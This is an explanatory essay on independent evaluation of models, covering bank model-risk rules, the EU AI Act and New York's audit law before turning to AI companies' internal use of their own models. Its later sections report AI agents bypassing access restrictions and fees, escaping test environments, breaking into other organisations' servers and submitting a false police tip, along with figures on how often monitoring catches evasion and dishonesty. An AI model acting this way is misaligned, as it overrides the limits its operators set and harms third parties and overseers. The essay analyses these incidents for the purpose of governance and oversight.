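On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced SR 11-7 with the much shorter *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2. It keeps effective challenge, and the people who provide it still need expertise, "sufficient independence to maintain objectivity", and enough standing in the organisation to bring about changes.

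SR 26-2 no longer includes the general expectation that validators should not be responsible for developing or using the model. Under the new guidance, the quality of validation depends on how rigorous and effective the review is "rather than on organizational structure". Banks should still define who does what and pay attention to conflicts of interest, including those between development and validation groups. But a bank could now argue that a colleague from the developers' team is independent enough if her review is good.

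The law firm Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) calls the approach in SR 26-2 a notable shift from the old text's detailed treatment of reporting lines, pay and the authority to challenge developers. SR 26-2 also drops the old text's analysis of overrides and its procedures for verifying a model's code. It says user feedback can improve later versions of a model, but a bank that waits for feedback will miss cases where staff overrule a score without telling anyone.

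Three other changes narrow the guidance's reach. The agencies expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, up from $1 billion by Orrick's account. A smaller bank may still find it relevant if it has many complex models or unusual activities. The definition of a model now covers only complex methods based on statistical, economic or financial theories, and excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic and rule-based software without such a theory behind it. SR 11-7 had singled out spreadsheets and other user-built tools as particularly prone to model risk. If the benefits office were a bank, a score built from hand-written rules like the address rule might fall outside the new definition. The new text also excludes generative and agentic AI, which the agencies consider too new and fast-changing to cover.

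SR 26-2 isn't binding. The agencies state that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". In a footnote, they keep the power to act against violations of law and against unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of model risk. A bank can therefore let a developer validate her own model without breaking a rule in the guidance, but supervisors can still act if the model endangers the bank.

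### Was independence worth demanding?

Supporters of the rewrite argue that examiners had treated sensible advice as a checklist. MathWorks' *Responding to SR 26-2* (2026), from a company that sells modelling software, relays a former senior regulator's view that some examiners treated the old guidance as a set of requirements, even at banks whose size or use of models didn't justify it. The American Bankers Association had asked for an update in October 2025, according to ABA Banking Journal's *ABA makes recommendations for AI policy, regulatory reform* (2025). ABA Banking Journal's *OCC to ease examination, licensing requirements for community banks* (2025) reports that the OCC promised that same month not to criticise a bank solely for how often or how widely it validated its models.

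The cost argument is strongest for small banks. A bank with only two people who understand its credit model, one of whom built it, can't create a separate validation department. It can hire an outsider or have the other person review the model. At a meeting described in ProSight's *How SR 26-2 Changes the Model Risk Playbook*, Oden, an industry speaker, said that external or shared validation could be defensible if the validators had the expertise and authority to challenge developers. This supports flexibility for small banks, but SR 26-2 gives the same flexibility to the largest banks, which can easily afford a separate team.

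The rigour of a review is also harder to inspect than reporting lines. An examiner can see from an organisation chart whether the validator reports to the developer, but she has to repeat part of a review to judge how rigorous it was. As a compromise, SR 11-7 suggested looking for cases where validation had led the bank to change a model. Such cases are useful evidence, although a bank with few of them may have either good models or timid validators.

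The new emphasis on materiality raises a similar problem. If a bank decides that a model is immaterial, it may only need to list the model and monitor it. MathWorks expects examiners to pay more attention to how independently banks make this judgement, because the judgement determines how much scrutiny each model receives. A developer who classifies her own model can avoid a demanding review by calling the model immaterial, without having to influence the review itself.

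The American Banker opinion piece *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* agrees that the old framework did not suit large language models but objects that the agencies removed it without a replacement. It adds that examiners will still ask banks how they challenge their AI systems. It also says that the Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, once found that SR 11-7 was a "rule" even though it was labeled guidance. That finding concerned a law requiring agencies to submit their rules to Congress and didn't make the guidance binding on banks.

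Neither side has offered figures on whether banks with separate validators catch more errors. The agencies based the 2011 text on supervisory and industry experience, and the 2026 text on supervisory experience, industry feedback and advances in modelling. The violence risk studies are a reason to be cautious about giving up independence, although bias may explain only part of their result. Arguably, SR 26-2 is right about what matters but gives up a sign of quality that supervisors could easily check and doesn't specify what they should check instead.

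#### AI that writes and acts

The OCC partly filled the gap for generative and agentic AI on 4 November 2026, with a framework for its examiners. It uses the Trump administration's term "Super Intelligence" for what most people call AI. According to National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks’ Use of “Super Intelligence”*, one of the framework's six parts, assurance, covers testing, documentation and independent review. The framework creates no new requirements, and Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems* (2026) reports that the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it.

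The framework places heavier demands on users than on builders. A person who approves an AI system's actions needs the expertise, information, authority and capacity to reject or stop them, and Greenberg Traurig notes that a large volume of approvals can undermine this oversight. The analyst with 50 changes to approve in a five-hour day would not meet these requirements, whoever had built the system. Risk depends on what a system can do as well as on how sophisticated it is. The OCC gives the example of a simple rule-based agent that can start payments, which may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff write drafts.

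### The Bank of England's version

The UK kept the structural requirement that the US dropped. The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, published *Model risk management principles for banks* (SS1/23) in 2023, and it took effect on 17 May 2024. Under SS1/23, every model has an owner who is accountable for its development, implementation and use. The owner "could also be the model developer or user", so one person may build a model, use it and answer for it.

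Someone who develops a model may not validate it, and validators should have no stake in its approval. To meet the authority's expectations, banks must also show that validators have separate reporting lines from developers and owners. Validators are less strictly separated from users, since users, owners and validators share responsibility for monitoring a running model. There seems to be no explicit rule against a user validating a model she doesn't own, although she might well have a stake in the result.

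Unlike SR 26-2, SS1/23 asks banks to consider applying the relevant principles to complex rule-based systems that have a material effect on decisions, even if these don't count as models. A bank rule like the address rule could therefore get an independent review in London but go without one in New York.

SS1/23 covers only banks, building societies and large investment firms that have permission to calculate their capital requirements with their own models. That leaves out most small institutions, and those it covers can adjust the work to their size and the complexity of their models. In its *Low Impact Amendments Finalisation April 2026* (2026), the Prudential Regulation Authority clarified that a bank has 12 months after it gets this permission to meet the expectations in SS1/23. These are supervisory expectations, not legal rules, but banks must still assess themselves against the principles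 every year and name a senior manager responsible for the framework, so ignoring SS1/23 would be much harder to defend than ignoring SR 26-2.

### Provider and deployer in the EU

The EU's 2024 AI Act divides duties between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority. Most of the duties concern high-risk systems, which include those public authorities use to assess eligibility for benefits and many used in hiring and consumer credit. Software that only follows rules written entirely by people generally doesn't count as AI under the Act, so the Act would cover a trained model that scores benefits claims but might not cover a list of hand-written rules.

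The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, check the data, document the design, make sure people can oversee it, and monitor how it performs after release. The deployer must follow the instructions, keep the logs, and put suitable people in charge of oversight. If the deployer has reason to think the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, it must tell the provider and the authorities, and stop using the system.

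These duties would help with the kind of failure that delayed repairs to Horizon's reused-records fault by a year. But a deployer passes on only what it recognises as a risk, so a manager who treats each wrongly flagged claim as a one-off could still keep the reports to himself and believe he was complying.

The Act is much less strict about who evaluates the system. For most high-risk uses outside regulated products, including benefits, hiring and credit, the provider assesses whether its own system meets the requirements. No outside body has to agree, though the authorities can investigate later. SR 11-7 took almost the opposite approach, separating the evaluator from builders and users but letting those two decide how to divide their work.

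The duties for these high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The EU's "digital omnibus", a package of amendments to its digital laws, postpones them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices and machinery.

#### When one organisation is both

An organisation that builds a high-risk system for its own use is both provider and deployer, because putting a system into service includes supplying it for one's own use. Amsterdam would have been both if the Act had applied when the city developed Smart Check. A city that hires a contractor can also be both, because the definition of a provider includes organisations that have a system developed for them. Rotterdam would therefore probably have been the provider of the model that Accenture helped to build, if the city put it into service under its own name.

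Such a city has both sets of duties, but the Act doesn't require it to give them to different people. The six-person unit in the benefits office could write the instructions for its score, follow them, monitor the results and report problems to itself. Some of the duties would then achieve little. For example, the unit can't warn itself about the address rule if it hasn't noticed that the rule is a problem. Other duties, such as keeping logs and documentation, would still help, because an outsider could use the records later to reconstruct what went wrong.

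A deployer also becomes a provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system already on the market, substantially modifies such a system, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. For example, if the benefits office buys a general tool for summarising documents and uses it to rank claimants by suspected error, the office takes on the provider's duties for that use.

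That is sensible, because the original provider never tested the tool on benefit claims. But the rule on modifications could discourage buyers from correcting faults. Suppose the office buys a scoring tool, discovers that it treats tenants on short leases unfairly, and has an analyst who could retrain it. If retraining counts as a substantial modification, the office must take over the provider's duties to correct the fault, so it may prefer to wait for the provider to do it, even if that takes months. Changes that the provider planned for in its original assessment don't count as substantial, so a buyer could ask the provider to include such corrections in that assessment.

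#### Responsibility for automation bias

The Act's division of duties is particularly ill-suited to automation bias. Article 14 requires providers to deliver a high-risk system in a way that enables the people overseeing it to remain aware of their tendency to rely on it too much. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that this bias arises among the deployer's staff and that the provider controls only some of its causes. A provider can design the screen and write the instructions, for example, but can't set an investigator's workload.

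Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but it doesn't mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that courts could plausibly read it together with Article 14, which does, so that deployers would also have to make their staff aware of the bias to the extent that they control its causes. They acknowledge that this is an interpretation. Without that reading, a provider could treat its duty as just adding a warning to the manual, and the deployer could leave its staff's workload unchanged.

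Awareness of bias may be the wrong target. Reducing an investigator's quota could make her less likely to accept a wrong score without making her more aware of her bias. A warning could also make her reject so many correct scores that she introduces more errors than she removes. Laux and Ruschemeier note that the Act could encourage providers to prefer such overcorrection, while the harm falls on the deployer and the people affected by the decisions.

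The duty is also hard to enforce. A court can't tell from one bad decision whether the score biased an investigator, because she might have made the same mistake without it. It would need many decisions, or an expert to examine the working conditions and the logs. If the time stamps show that she approved 40 files in 40 minutes, she probably wasn't checking them.

For some decisions, people also disagree about what the right answer was. In an example Laux and Ruschemeier take from other researchers, a provider of hiring software treats a group's selection rate as unfair if it is below 80 percent of the highest group's rate. The software picks three of ten women and four of ten men, so the women's rate is 75 percent of the men's. The employer's overseer may still think the selection was fair, and EU discrimination law doesn't bind her to the provider's threshold. If she accepts the result,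 it isn't clear whether she deferred to the machine or made a defensible judgement.

Laux and Ruschemeier want the technical standards that accompany the Act to refer to current research on automation bias. They suggest that the best remedy might be to test each oversight arrangement by experiment, but doubt that legislators would impose the cost on every high-risk system. They also warn that providers can decide for themselves that some systems are exempt from the high-risk category, for example because the system only supports a human decision. This exemption shouldn't affect the benefits score, because it isn't available for systems that profile individuals.

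### New York City's outside auditors

New York City separates the evaluator from the tool's builder and user more strictly than any of the rules above. Its Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, prohibits employers from using certain automated tools for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year. The auditor must not have helped use, develop or distribute the tool, and during the audit must not work for the employer or the vendor or have a financial interest in either. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates in the city about the tool.

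The independent auditor has a narrow task. The auditor calculates how often the tool selects or favours people of different sexes, races and ethnicities, and divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate. The tool in the previous example would get an impact ratio of 0.75 for women. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish this figure and continue to use the tool. The auditor also doesn't have to check whether the tool picks good employees, and a tool that chose people at random would get ratios close to 1.

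Few employers seem to have published audits. For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers may not have broken the law, because many may not use such tools, and the law covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces human discretion. An employer that decides its recruiters give more weight to other factors than to the tool can conclude that it doesn't need an audit, and outsiders can't check. The researchers called this "null compliance" because a missing report could mean either that an employer is exempt or that it is ignoring the law.

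Enforcement has been weak too. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reported that the city's consumer and worker protection department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The department relied mostly on complaints, but rejected applicants are unlikely to complain about a tool they don't know exists.

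The New York experience suggests that an independence rule achieves little if the organisation decides for itself whether the rule applies. The same weakness could affect a US bank that classifies its own models as immaterial. Because so few New York employers published an audit, their experience doesn't show that independent audits are useless.

### Voluntary standards and AI developers

NIST's framework for managing AI risks is more moderate. It recommends regular assessments by internal experts who were not front-line developers of the system, by independent assessors, or by both. Users, specialists in the field and affected communities may also be consulted. An investigator in the benefits office could therefore assess the score, as long as she hadn't helped to build it. Elsewhere, the framework describes a stricter best practice, in which the people who verify and validate a model are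 separate from both those who build it and those who use it. The framework is voluntary, and organisations can adapt it to their size and the risks they are willing to accept.

Illinois will impose a stricter separation on the largest AI developers. SB 315, signed in July 2026, takes effect at the start of 2027 and requires them to undergo annual independent audits from 2028. It applies to companies that build the most advanced models, not to a city that uses one to score claims.

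None of these rules requires an organisation to keep a system's builders from using it every day. The AI Act comes closest, because it sets separate duties for building and using a system, but it doesn't require different people to carry them out. The benefits office's six-person unit could satisfy every rule in the table that applied to it if the office arranged an independent evaluation where a rule requires one.

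| Rule | Roles separated | Binding? | Exceptions for small organisations |
|---|---|---|---|
| SR 11-7 (US, 2011 to April 2026) | Evaluator from builder and user | No, but some examiners treated it as a requirement | Simpler measures for banks with few models |
| SR 26-2 (US, since April 2026) | Evaluator needs "sufficient independence", with no set structure | No | Mainly for banks with over $30 billion in assets |
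| OCC framework for generative and agentic AI (US, November 2026) | Independent review is one thing examiners may consider | No | Examiners take size and complexity into account |
| SS1/23 (UK) | Evaluator from builder and owner | Supervisory expectation | Only for firms approved to use their own capital models, and proportionate to size |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Separate duties for provider and deployer, but one organisation may be both, and most providers assess themselves | Yes, from December 2027 for uses such as benefits and hiring | Simpler documentation and quality management for some small firms |
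| Local Law 144 (New York City) | Auditor from builder, distributor and user | Yes | None based on size |
| NIST framework (US) | Evaluator from front-line developers | No | Organisations adapt it to their needs |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Auditor from developer | Yes, with audits from 2028 | Only for large developers of advanced AI |

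## AI companies as daily users of their own models

The companies that build the most advanced AI models are also among their heaviest users. At Anthropic, OpenAI and their main competitors, the companies' own models write most of the code and do a growing share of the research, often before customers can use them. This makes AI companies the largest current case of organizations using a system they build themselves. The case is unusual because some of the models' work goes into training their successors.

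In June 2026 Anthropic cited "the ability of recent models to accelerate their own development" as its reason for limiting how well Claude helps customers with requests aimed at developing frontier models, the most capable kind (quoted in Willison, 2026). Customers can't see when the limit applies. The limit could make some faults harder to find. If only Anthropic's staff can use the model at full strength for this work, nobody outside the company will come across the model's mistakes there. A customer who gets a poor answer also can't tell whether the cause is a fault or the limit.

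### How a general-purpose model differs from a score

The benefits score does one job, and an analyst can read its rules, rerun a claim and compare the result with the specification. A general-purpose model takes instructions in ordinary language for tasks as different as drafting an email and rewriting a database program, so nobody can specify in advance what it should do in every case.

An AI company's staff also know less about their model than the analysts know about the score. The analyst who wrote the address rule can point to the line of code, but a model's strange behaviour usually can't be traced to one because it came out of training. Staff know what data and rewards they used, but they have to investigate the behaviour by experiment, much as an outsider would.

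Models that work as agents also act on their own. An investigator can close a file that a scoring system wrongly flagged, but when an agent submits a form, the form has already gone out by the time anyone reads the record. Having a person approve every action would use up much of the time the agent saves, so a company that wants to keep that time needs automated checks.

An AI company that uses its own models still has the advantage behind "you build it, you run it", because the people who find a fault work for the company that can retrain the model, restrict its tools or switch it off. But making developers carry pagers worked at Amazon because they lost sleep when there was a fault. If an AI agent gets around an obstacle improperly, the person who gave it the task still gets the result on time, so the fault gives them no reason to complain.

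A model may also write the tests and monitoring programs that its developers use to check the next model, and a mistake in these could hide other mistakes. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested models acting as coding assistants inside an AI lab and found no confirmed sabotage. This is somewhat reassuring about deliberate interference, but an unintentional mistake in a monitoring program could do as much damage.

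### Checks during training, internal use and release

Anthropic's publications from 2026 describe different checks at different stages:

| Stage | What happens | Checks |
|---|---|---|
| Training and testing | The model practises tasks, and staff measure what it can do | A program that blocks attempts to leave the test environment, and searches of the records |
| Internal use | Staff and agents use the model for the company's own work | Automated monitoring, and reports on unintended actions |
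| Release | Customers get the model | Safeguards against misuse, a system card describing the model's tests and known problems, and regular risk reports |

According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the blocking program watches in real time for a model that is trying to escape its test environment or has unexpectedly reached the internet, then stops the action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person. Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents* lists further measures that Anthropic adopted after a series of incidents in the summer of 2026, such as explicit instructions about the limits of a test and a technical check that the environment is isolated. The company paused its cybersecurity tests and some of its riskier training while it put the new controls in place.

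In one respect, models have less protection around them before release than after it. Anthropic explained in July that the models in those incidents had their ordinary safety training but ran without the misuse safeguards and monitoring it usually adds for customers. There is a good reason for this: testers can't measure what a model could do for an attacker if the safeguards keep stopping it. But the company therefore removes safeguards when it knows least about the model, and relies on the test environment to contain any mistakes.

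Monitoring after the fact can cover far more work than people could read. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, by hugobowne, summarises figures that Anthropic published for Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model. The company's monitoring found the model getting round a restriction in fewer than 0.01 percent of its responses and being clearly dishonest in fewer than 0.0002 percent. Even at these rates, if a company's staff and agents produced 10 million responses a day (an invented figure), there could be up to 1,000 evasions and 20 clearly dishonest responses among them. The rates also leave out anything the monitoring failed to recognise.

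### What internal use reveals early

A company that studies its own models at work can find a fault and reduce it in the next version. In one test of destructive actions during coding, described in the same summary, Opus 4.6 took such actions 40 to 48 percent of the time and the newer Mythos Preview 18 to 25 percent. These figures allow a comparison between the two models, but they don't indicate how often either would do damage in ordinary work, because the testers had written the beginning of each response.

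Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four other kinds of behaviour. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, bypassed data access restrictions, and used link-shortening services to avoid limits in one of its tools.

Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that, during a researcher's own use of Claude Mythos 5, the model found a way to query a state agency's database without paying the fee. The same model had reached a local government's data in a similar way in a formal evaluation. The researcher's case is useful because staff might otherwise dismiss odd behaviour in an evaluation as a product of the artificial setting.

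Several models had also used link shorteners to get around limits that Anthropic had set partly for security. A customer who saw one such case might have dismissed it, but Anthropic had records from several models and could see a pattern, as the benefits office could with a shared log of errors.

Anthropic calls most of this behaviour "persistence", meaning that when Claude can't complete a task as given, it works around a restriction instead of stopping. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026) reports that the company is changing its training to make this less likely. Staff are unlikely to catch persistence just by using the model, because a researcher who asks for figures and receives them has little reason to check how the model got them.

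### Incidents that took months to find

Some of the more serious incidents went unnoticed for months. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that in July the company searched about 141,000 transcripts, or records of what a model did during a task, and found three cybersecurity tests in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The search missed some transcripts, which staff came across in August while gathering material for METR, an independent nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Those transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January. METR's request had exposed a gap in the company's search before METR read the missing transcripts.

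Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access selected 9.2 million of them, or about 2 percent, and Claude reviewed those. This process found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

Finding the known incidents again is a sensible test of a search, but four is a small number. If a search missed 30 percent of incidents, independently of one another, it would still find all four 24 percent of the time. All four also came from tests built by one outside partner, so a search that found one would probably find the others. And Claude was reviewing models from its own company, and models from the same company often share blind spots.

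#### A false tip to the police

On 18 July 2026, an automated test had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was on a Philadelphia police website that collects tips about unsolved murders. The model filled in the form as though the sender remembered seeing someone who matched the suspect's description near a street named on the page, but the page described no suspect.

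Claude's instructions prohibited logging in and sharing personal information but not submitting forms. At least part of the error was therefore in the specification, as with the address rule. Based on the transcript, Anthropic thought Claude was producing example content and not trying to deceive anyone, but said further analysis might change this view.

A better instruction would have helped but might not have been enough. In another evaluation, the staff told the same model to stop before submitting a form, but it submitted several because it predicted that one more confirmation page would follow.

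Anthropic discovered the false tip on 28 September, 72 days after it was submitted, and told the police nine days later, on 7 October, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*. By then the company had stopped the automated test and added a validation step for future ones. The police checked the website's records and found that it had marked the tip as spam, so no investigator received it. The police's own system had stopped the error, although they didn't know they were part of a test. If the tip had got through, detectives could have followed a false lead for more than eleven weeks before Anthropic warned them.

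Anthropic judged that the cases in its report had "minimal real-world impact" and were significantly less severe than the earlier cybersecurity incidents. The police accepted that their safeguards had limited the effect, but called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Both judgements can be right, because the harm was small, partly thanks to someone else's spam filter, but the delay would have been the same if the harm had been large.

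Anthropic also built the model, ran the test and rated the severity of what went wrong. This is similar to a bank developer deciding that her own model is immaterial. However, Anthropic published the cases and notified the agencies involved, which gave the police a chance to disagree.

After these discoveries, Anthropic cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This is reasonable because it protects websites whose owners never agreed to take part. But a model may not make the same mistakes on a copy of a website as on the real one, so some faults that internal tests would have found may now appear first in customers' work.

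### Evaluators who depend on the company

Outside evaluators have less reason than the company to play down a fault, but they need its records and staff to find one. A dispute at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, shows how easily this arrangement can break down.

In July, OpenAI revealed that a group of its agents had escaped from a testing environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get information for a task. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. In October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, who had been its main technical contact with METR.

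*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports OpenAI's explanation that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". The company's full statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, refers to a breach of trust beyond what the researchers had described. OpenAI said that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors.

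The researchers gave a different account of the firings. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*, Korbak said the reason given was how Korbak had communicated with METR, with no details and nothing in writing. Korbak replied that talking to METR was the job, and suspected that the real reason was months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni denied leaking the company's intellectual property and said OpenAI had complained of too much contact with outside safety organisations.

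In an open letter, the three fired researchers wrote that they had communicated with outsiders in coordination with board members and senior executives. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that they also said Wang had accidentally opened a sensitive email and told an executive about it. They urged OpenAI not to use the dismissals as a pretext for withdrawing from its work with outside auditors.

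OpenAI has not published the evidence that would settle which account is right. A company needs rules about what its staff may share, and a conscientious safety researcher can break one. But an accusation without details is almost impossible to rebut.

The effect on error detection depends only partly on who is right. An evaluator who receives 10,000 transcripts can't easily tell that another 1,000 are missing, or which ones puzzled the engineers, unless someone inside the company says so. If the remaining staff think such a conversation could get them fired, they will say less, and the evaluator may not notice. OpenAI could reduce this risk by writing down what staff may share with each evaluator, and by letting someone outside their line of management decide unclear cases.

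Outside evaluation matters more if a company has fewer separate internal checks. By mid-August, OpenAI had dissolved its Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, and given its duties to other groups, according to OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database. Those groups may do the work just as well, but if they also release products, the change moves evaluation closer to people with a stake in the result.

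### When the tester makes the mistake

Using separate testers also introduces errors. All four cybersecurity incidents at Anthropic happened in tests from the same outside partner. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes the open internet connection in these tests to a misunderstanding between the two companies. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access. Anthropic and the partner each had only part of the information needed to notice that the description was wrong, a common problem when two organisations divide work.

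The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar experience. It doesn't sell the models, so it has no commercial reason to hide their faults. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute tests models with open internet access and some safety filters off, to learn what they could do for a malicious user. On 28 July 2026, its security team noticed unusual data transfers out of its systems during a routine cybersecurity test.

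AISI eventually counted 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents*. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. AISI knew of no real-world harm.

AISI was partly responsible for the models' behaviour. Cyber Daily reports that the institute had set up tasks incorrectly, so they had no apparent solution, and this pushed the models towards more extreme attempts. The testers had also assumed that they didn't need to tell models with safety training not to manipulate people. But the institute also saw signs of deception in the agents' behaviour, and had not expected anything so severe. In October, AISI published a further investigation into why Mythos 5 had attempted an unsanctioned attack.

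AISI's security team noticed the problem during the test, while Anthropic took 72 days to find the false police tip. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because unusual data transfers are easier to spot than one short form. Still, either kind of organisation could copy the practice of having a security team watch what leaves the system, whoever runs the test.

### The law on internal use

Many product rules apply only once a company puts something on the market, so they don't cover a model that the company uses for months without releasing. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including those from internal use, such as a model getting around the company's oversight. They must also regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risks from internal use.

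SB 53 sets a high threshold for catastrophic risk, which it defines as a risk that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, but a false tip that ended up in a spam folder would almost certainly not count as one. The law also protects whistleblowers who take serious concerns to the authorities or to people inside the company with the power to investigate. As an outside evaluator, METR belongs to neither group, so these protections would be of limited use to a researcher in trouble for speaking to it.

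New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires AI developers with annual revenue over $500 million to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. A shorter deadline helps only once the company knows about the incident. If Anthropic had been required to tell the Philadelphia police within 72 hours of discovering the incident, they would have heard by 1 October instead of 7 October, which would have shortened the 81-day delay by six days. Better detection could have saved far more time. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028 under SB 315, and auditors could at least examine how well a company detects incidents.

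On the day Anthropic published its October report, Trump administration officials said they now required AI companies to notify affected parties and deal with security incidents involving their models, according to Ghaffary's *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*. This requirement is closer to what the Philadelphia police wanted than a report to a state office about catastrophic risks would be.

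#### The EU's research exemption

The EU's AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Some lawyers therefore argue that it doesn't apply to models still in testing, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. The European Commission enforces the Act's rules for general-purpose models, and one of its officials agreed that it won't apply them during the test phase. But the official said the Act does apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

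KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* cites Article 55, which requires providers of the riskiest general-purpose models to assess and reduce risks that arise from developing them, document their safety tests and report serious incidents. This is another reason to think these duties apply during development, since a duty to manage development risks would achieve little if it began only afterwards.

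Both readings have drawbacks. If the exemption covers all testing, a company could keep its most capable model for its own use and have fewer duties than a competitor that releases a weaker one. The official's reading partly fixes this, but under it the Act applies only after a model has escaped, and a risk assessment is most useful before then.

Everyday internal use raises a further difficulty because a model that writes a company's software may not be in testing. The Act's preamble excludes a company's own model from the duties for general-purpose models if the company uses it purely for internal processes. Those processes must not be essential to providing a product or service to others, and they must not affect people's rights. An AI company whose unreleased model writes much of the code for its products would have trouble meeting the first condition. However, a preamble guides how a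 law is interpreted and doesn't itself create duties.

The Commission may soon have to defend its interpretation. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies as early as that month, though it might wait until January. People familiar with the matter said that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, despite the exemption. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had requested information and was studying the replies, which it received on 24 November. If the Commission finds a violation, it can fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.
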